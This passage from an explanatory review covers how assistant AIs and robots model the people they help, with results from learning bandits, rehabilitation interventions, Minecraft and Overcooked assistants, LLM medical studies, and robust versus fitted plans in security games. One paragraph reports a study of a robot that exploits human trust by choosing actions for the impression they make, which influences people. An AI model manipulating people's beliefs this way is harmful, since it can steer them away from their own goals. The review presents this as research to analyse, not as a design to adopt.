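A robot with the right model helped four of the five learners. The exception was the Gittins learner, who does so well alone that an imperfectly trained robot could only do harm. A robot that ignored learning altogether left four of the five worse off, and the greedy learner lost more from it than they would have gained from a robot with the right model. Even a robot that knew the person was learning lowered the reward in 11 of the 20 pairings where it assumed the wrong kind of learner.

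The damage comes from treating the person's experiments as informed choices. If the robot settles on whatever the person requested early, the person never sees the rewards of the other options and so never asks for them. The paper proves that a greedy learner can get stuck on a worse option forever when the robot always picks the most requested one. In a variant of the task, the robot chose in each round between acting itself and letting the person act. With a correct model of the learner, it first tried the options so that the person could see their rewards, then watched what the person asked for, and then stayed with the option that seemed best. A robot that assumed the person already knew the rewards skipped the first stage.

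Inference also got worse. The researchers calculated what an observer who assumed noisy optimality would believe after seeing five requests. For three of the five learners, the observer gave the true payoff probabilities less weight on average after seeing the requests than before.

The win-stay learner did poorly alone but was the easiest to help, because each of its requests reveals whether the last option gave a reward. With help from an assistant that had the right model, this learner's regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across 12 learners, regret with help tended to be lower when the early requests revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

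Designers who do not know which learner they face could apply the criteria from the last section to the table. The robot trained for the greedy learner has the highest average and the smallest maximum regret, 2.81. A designer planning for the worst case would switch the robot off, because the Gittins learner does worse by 1.09 even with this robot than it does alone. The paper does not explain why a robot trained for the greedy learner works so well with other learners, and the result may be specific to this task.

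### Why some errors cost more than others

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory of help on the fact that an error in the human model matters only if it changes the assistant's plan. In its example, a patient has to do unpleasant exercises for a long time to recover the use of a shoulder. At each step, the assistant can do nothing, encourage the patient to think about the future, or make the exercise feel less of a burden, perhaps with a badge. The effect of either intervention lasts one step. The assistant models the patient as moving along a chain of stages with recovery at one end.

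Nofshin and colleagues call two human models equivalent if the assistant's best plan is the same for both. In their chain model, the best plan always divides the stages into three zones. Far from the goal, no help is enough to make the patient act. Closer to it, the patient acts only with help, and closer still, the patient continues without it. If the best plan for a person has this form, some chain can represent that person without making the assistant's plan worse, even if the chain predicts their behaviour poorly. For example, a patient who responds badly to encouragement is equivalent to one who doesn't respond at all, because the assistant should leave both alone.

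A small calculation shows how the tolerance can differ between parameters. Suppose that recovery is worth 10, each exercise costs 1, quitting is worth 0, and the patient discounts with $\gamma = 0.5$. With $k$ steps to go, carrying on is worth

$$10\gamma^k - (1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{k-1}).$$

This value is 1 at two steps from the goal and −0.5 at three, so the patient quits at three. Help that lowers the felt burden of each exercise by 0.5 raises the value at three steps to 0.375, but the value at four steps is still −0.31. The assistant should therefore help only at three steps. It reaches the same plan from a range of wrong estimates, as long as it gets the other numbers right.

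| What the assistant estimates | True value | Range that gives the same plan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of recovery | 10 | 7 to 14 |
| Cost of each exercise | 1 | 0.83 to 1.21 |
| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

The discount factor has the narrowest relative range because its error compounds over the remaining steps, while the value of recovery enters the calculation only once.

Nofshin and colleagues tested the chain model on 200 simulated patients per experiment, breaking one assumption at a time. In most tests, one of the patient's parameters varied at random from step to step. In others, the patient chose erratically, or moved on a grid that the assistant had to reduce to a single measure of progress. The table compares the assistant's average reward in the sixth episode with that of the best of five simpler methods. Values closer to zero are better.

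| What broke the assumption | Small error: chain | Small error: best other | Large error: chain | Large error: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of recovery varies | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Chance of dropping out varies | −5.0 | −14.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 |
| Discount factor varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Patient chooses erratically | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Cost of exercise varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
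| Wrong distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

Nofshin and colleagues count the chain as better in 9 of their 12 tests with small errors, although its reported average is better in 10. With large errors, its average is better in 7 of 12, and many of those differences are within the statistical uncertainty. As in the calculation above, variation in the value of recovery had little effect, while large variation in the discount factor eliminated the chain's advantage.

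The losses in the two worst rows have different causes. When the burden of exercise varied, even an assistant that knew the patient's true parameters earned less, so part of the loss comes from the patient being hard to help rather than from a wrong model. Nofshin and colleagues suggest measuring things that predict the burden, such as mood. In the other row, the loss comes from the assistant's own error about the distance to the goal, which makes it misjudge where help works and help too early or too late. Errors about the distance to dropping out did less harm.

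These results leave out simulated patients whom even the fully informed assistant could not get to the goal. Nofshin and colleagues also did not test several errors at once, which is normal with a real patient.

*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* found that tolerance for errors was just as uneven in a different task. The assistant chooses which of two medical test results a doctor sees for each patient. The results are correlated, so the doctor estimates the missing one from the one shown. The doctor learns how much weight a test deserves only by seeing its results. The researchers gave the assistant one wrong input at a time, let it plan for 600 rounds, and scored the plan with the correct inputs.

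| Wrong input | Performance lost with a 50% error |
|---|---|
| How fast the doctor learns | 1.5% |
| The correlation used to calculate the doctor's expected error | 9.4% |
| The rule for estimating the missing result | 19.0% |

The likely reason is how long each mistake lasts. In this simulation, each viewing of a test removes about 9% of the doctor's remaining error about its weight, so removing 90% takes about 25 viewings. An assistant that assumes half the true learning rate overestimates this as about 49. It may keep switching between the tests for a few dozen patients too long, but the mistake then ends. An error about how the tests are related affects how good each choice looks for every patient, including the final choice of which test to keep showing. The experiment used a single pair of tests with a correlation of 0.8, so the exact percentages may not generalize.

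### From simulated people to real ones

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one version of their Minecraft assistant with each of their eight human models, then tested each version with the other seven, 100 times per pair. The versions trained with hybrids of imitation and planning generally performed best with human models they had not trained with. Like any test in simulation, this one could only include the kinds of error its designers thought of.

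An experiment with real participants compared one of those versions with an assistant that imitated a human helper. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Average helpfulness rating by real people, out of 5 |
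|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 1.7 |
| Plans with the hybrid human model | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | Not tested | 4.0 |

Real participants needed significantly fewer actions with the planning assistant than alone, which matches the ranking from the simulation. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others.

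We can't tell from this study how much a wrong human model harms real users, because the two AI assistants were trained by entirely different methods. No participant used an assistant trained on the unrealistically fast near-Boltzmann builder. Such an assistant might have waited for work that a real person never got round to, or it might have been nearly as good.

People in Laidlaw and colleagues' recordings act somewhat differently when they have help. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one imitation model on people building alone and another on people building with a human assistant. On recordings of assisted building, the second model gave the observed actions about 9% more probability on average. The difference is small, perhaps because the builder's job stays much the same in this task.

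In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues ran a more direct comparison in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They trained one AI cook with copies of itself and another with a model that imitated recorded human play. The first scored very well with its copies but much worse with people, because it relied on its partner to make the near-perfect moves its copies made. The second generally did better with people than the first.

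In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained a cook without human data, although that result had seemed to show that designers need it. They paired the cook with a varied group of artificial partners, including versions saved early in training that still played badly. It scored higher with people than a cook trained with a single, imperfect imitation of human players. The repair robot from You and colleagues similarly benefited from planning for a broad range of mistakes.

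Developers of language-model assistants face the same question, since they often test them with a second language model in the role of the user. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the cause might be and where to seek care. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group without them. When language models played the patients, they named one in about 60% of cases, so testing with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem. Part of the problem was that real people left out important symptoms. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

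Training with simulated users can still benefit real ones. *CollabLLM*, a 2025 paper by Shirley Wu and colleagues, trains a language model to value a reply by how the rest of the conversation would go with a simulated user. In tests with simulated users, task performance rose by 18.5% on average. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. These figures measure different things, so they do not show how much of the gain carried over to real users, but some of it clearly did. Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending assistance games to language models in much the same way, with a language model simulating the person and possibly further training on real chats. The medical results are a good reason to include that further training.

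A robot's assumptions about people can change how those people behave. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied how a robot should model a person who does not know its objective and tries to infer it from the robot's actions. They compared conservative, optimistic, rational and trusting models of the person. Under the trusting model, the robot assumes the person believes each of its actions is the best one for its objective. It can then choose actions partly for the impression they make. In a user study, this behaviour influenced people and made them more involved in the task.

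In this case, a more accurate human model is not necessarily safer. The robot uses people's trust to pursue its own objective more efficiently, which is good for them only if they share that objective. If the robot has inferred the wrong goal, an excellent model of trust could help it lead people further away from their own.

### Robust plans against fitted models

Researchers have compared robust planning with fitted human models in experiments on hundreds of people, but the people played as opponents in a security game. In this game, a defender randomly assigns a few guards to several targets. The attacker, played by a person, sees how likely each target is to be guarded and picks one to attack. Like an assistant, the defender has to predict a person's choice, but the defender benefits when the person fails.

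In an early study, Pita and Tambe (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games modelled on security at Los Angeles airport. The best of six methods combined robust planning with a simple model of anchoring, a human bias. Later studies compared the two approaches.

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, introduced a robust method called MATCH in 2012. It assumes that the attacker will probably choose the best target, $q$, and limits the damage if they don't. Let $U_a(j)$ and $U_d(j)$ be the attacker's and the defender's expected payoffs when the attacker chooses target $j$. MATCH maximises the defender's return $V$ against the best choice, subject to

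$$V-U_d(j)\;\le\;c\,\big[U_a(q)-U_a(j)\big]\quad\text{for every other target } j.$$

With $c=1$, an attacker who loses half a point by choosing another target can lower the defender's score by at most half a point. Setting $c=0$ gives the ordinary worst-case plan, and a very large $c$ gives the plan for a perfectly rational attacker. The method needs no data about people.

The rival method planned against an attacker who follows quantal response, which is Boltzmann rationality applied to the attacker's expected payoffs. Its $\beta$ was fitted to earlier games. Paid online volunteers attacked one of eight gates protected by three guards, and earned a bonus if they succeeded. In 100 new games with different payoffs, the robust plan did significantly better in 42 and the fitted plan did significantly better in 6. The other 52 showed no clear difference.

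The fitted model described these people poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 games. Pita and colleagues then refitted $\beta$ separately for 15 games and tested the new plans on 41 more people. The robust plan still did better than the new plans in 8 games and was not clearly different in the other 7, and the test rejected the refitted model in all 15. The retest somewhat favored the robust plan because it used only games that plan had already won. But the fitted values of $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value measured in one game was of little use in another.

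A year later the result was reversed. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the exponential form of quantal response but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum,

$$-9.85\,x + 0.37\,R + 0.15\,P,$$

where $x$ is the probability that the target is guarded, $R$ is the reward for success and $P$ is the (negative) penalty for failure. They call this model SUQR. It describes someone who weighs up the three numbers on the screen without multiplying them. An extra ten percentage points of protection deters this person as much as a loss of 2.7 points of reward, whatever is at stake. They fitted the weights to only 33 people playing 10 games, yet the predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of a separate set of 100 payoff structures, compared with 8% for quantal response.

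| Fitted model | Attackers | Games | Fitted plan better | No clear difference | Robust plan better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | Online volunteers, 8 targets | 100 | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| SUQR | Online volunteers, 8 targets | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR | Online volunteers, 24 targets | 22 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR, refitted | Online volunteers, 24 targets | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

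Together, the two studies distinguish an unknown parameter from a misspecified model. Refitting $\beta$ did not fix quantal response, because no value of $\beta$ described these people. A better formula, fitted to a modest amount of data, helped far more. Its advantage shrank when the players or the size of the game changed, but refitting on 388 choices in the larger game restored much of it.

The experts in the third SUQR comparison were current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online volunteers, with a fitted $\beta$ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. But a plan that assumed perfect rationality did worse against them than the SUQR plan in all 22 games, and significantly worse in 19.

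Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the same weighted sum in place of the attacker's expected payoff, and used the fitted model to choose $c$. Against this improved robust method, the SUQR plan was better in 5 games and worse in 3, with no clear difference in 14. Most of MATCH's disadvantage therefore came from its crude description of what attackers want. Designers can combine a good human model with a robust plan by using the model to predict which deviations attackers are likely to find attractive.

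Fitted models can also go wrong when the setting changes. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes later experiments in which people played poachers over several rounds. The SUQR weights fitted to these data implied that poachers liked heavily guarded areas, although the players were attacking areas with moderate to very low protection. A successor model, SHARP, accounts for how people distort probabilities and respond to experience. Players who had succeeded at one kind of target tended to choose similar targets in the next round, and those who had failed tended to avoid them.

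### Attackers who break ties the wrong way

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, used simulation to measure the harm from having the wrong model of an attacker. A defender hides decoys in a computer network, following either a plan that assumes a perfectly rational attacker or one that assumes quantal response. The researchers tested every combination of six assumed and six true values of $\beta$, from 0.5 to 50, in four games. However wrong its $\beta$ was, the quantal plan did better than the perfectly rational one in all 144 cases.

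In the game they studied most closely, the margins were only 0.03 to 0.49 points on returns of about −77. Their headline improvement of 46% to 175% comes from a separate set of 25 game settings and is hard to reconcile with these figures. They attribute the gap to how the plan for a perfectly rational attacker handles ties. The plan leaves five machines exactly equally attractive and forecasts a return of −76.92 on the assumption that the attacker will pick the one the defender prefers. An attacker with any noise in their choices spreads them over all five, and the defender gets about −77.45. In another game, the same optimistic assumption gave a forecast of −63.1, but the defender got about −80.

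The quantal plan also did well against most attackers who did not follow its formula. With $\beta$ fixed at 2, it beat the perfect-rationality plan against 12 of 18 simulated attackers and effectively tied against 2. Against the other 4, who mostly chose the single target they judged best, it scored 0.12 to 0.24 points lower. Rahman and colleagues also tried one plan for the average over the six values of $\beta$ and another for the worst of them. Their results were identical to two decimal places.

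### What carries over from opponents to people who want help

The problem with ties also applies to assistance. In the earlier lane example, a plan that counted on the driver choosing lane A would have been too optimistic, because the driver saw no reason to prefer it to lane B. An assistant should therefore look for plans that give the person a clear reason to do what the assistant expects, even if the forecast return is slightly lower.

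MATCH's limit on losses could also be useful in a modified form. If a person and an assistant share a reward and the person judges it correctly, both lose the same amount from any mistake, so the limit with $c=1$ holds automatically. The limit becomes useful when the person's judgement is wrong. The assistant could then require that the real loss from any action be at most $c$ times the loss the person perceives. Lane B breaks this rule for every value of $c$, because the driver perceives no loss and the real loss is 3.10. None of the security experiments tested the rule on people who were receiving help.

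The win rates do not carry over to assistance. An attacker's mistake often benefits the defender, while a mistake by someone receiving help usually hurts both that person and the assistant. Attackers also look for weaknesses in a plan, so caution is more valuable against them than with a cooperative user.

The players' task was also much simpler than most tasks that call for assistance. They saw all the payoffs and probabilities. In the direct comparisons between robust and fitted plans, they made a single choice in each game, so errors could not build up over many steps. The defender knew what the players were trying to achieve, so it could not infer the wrong goal.
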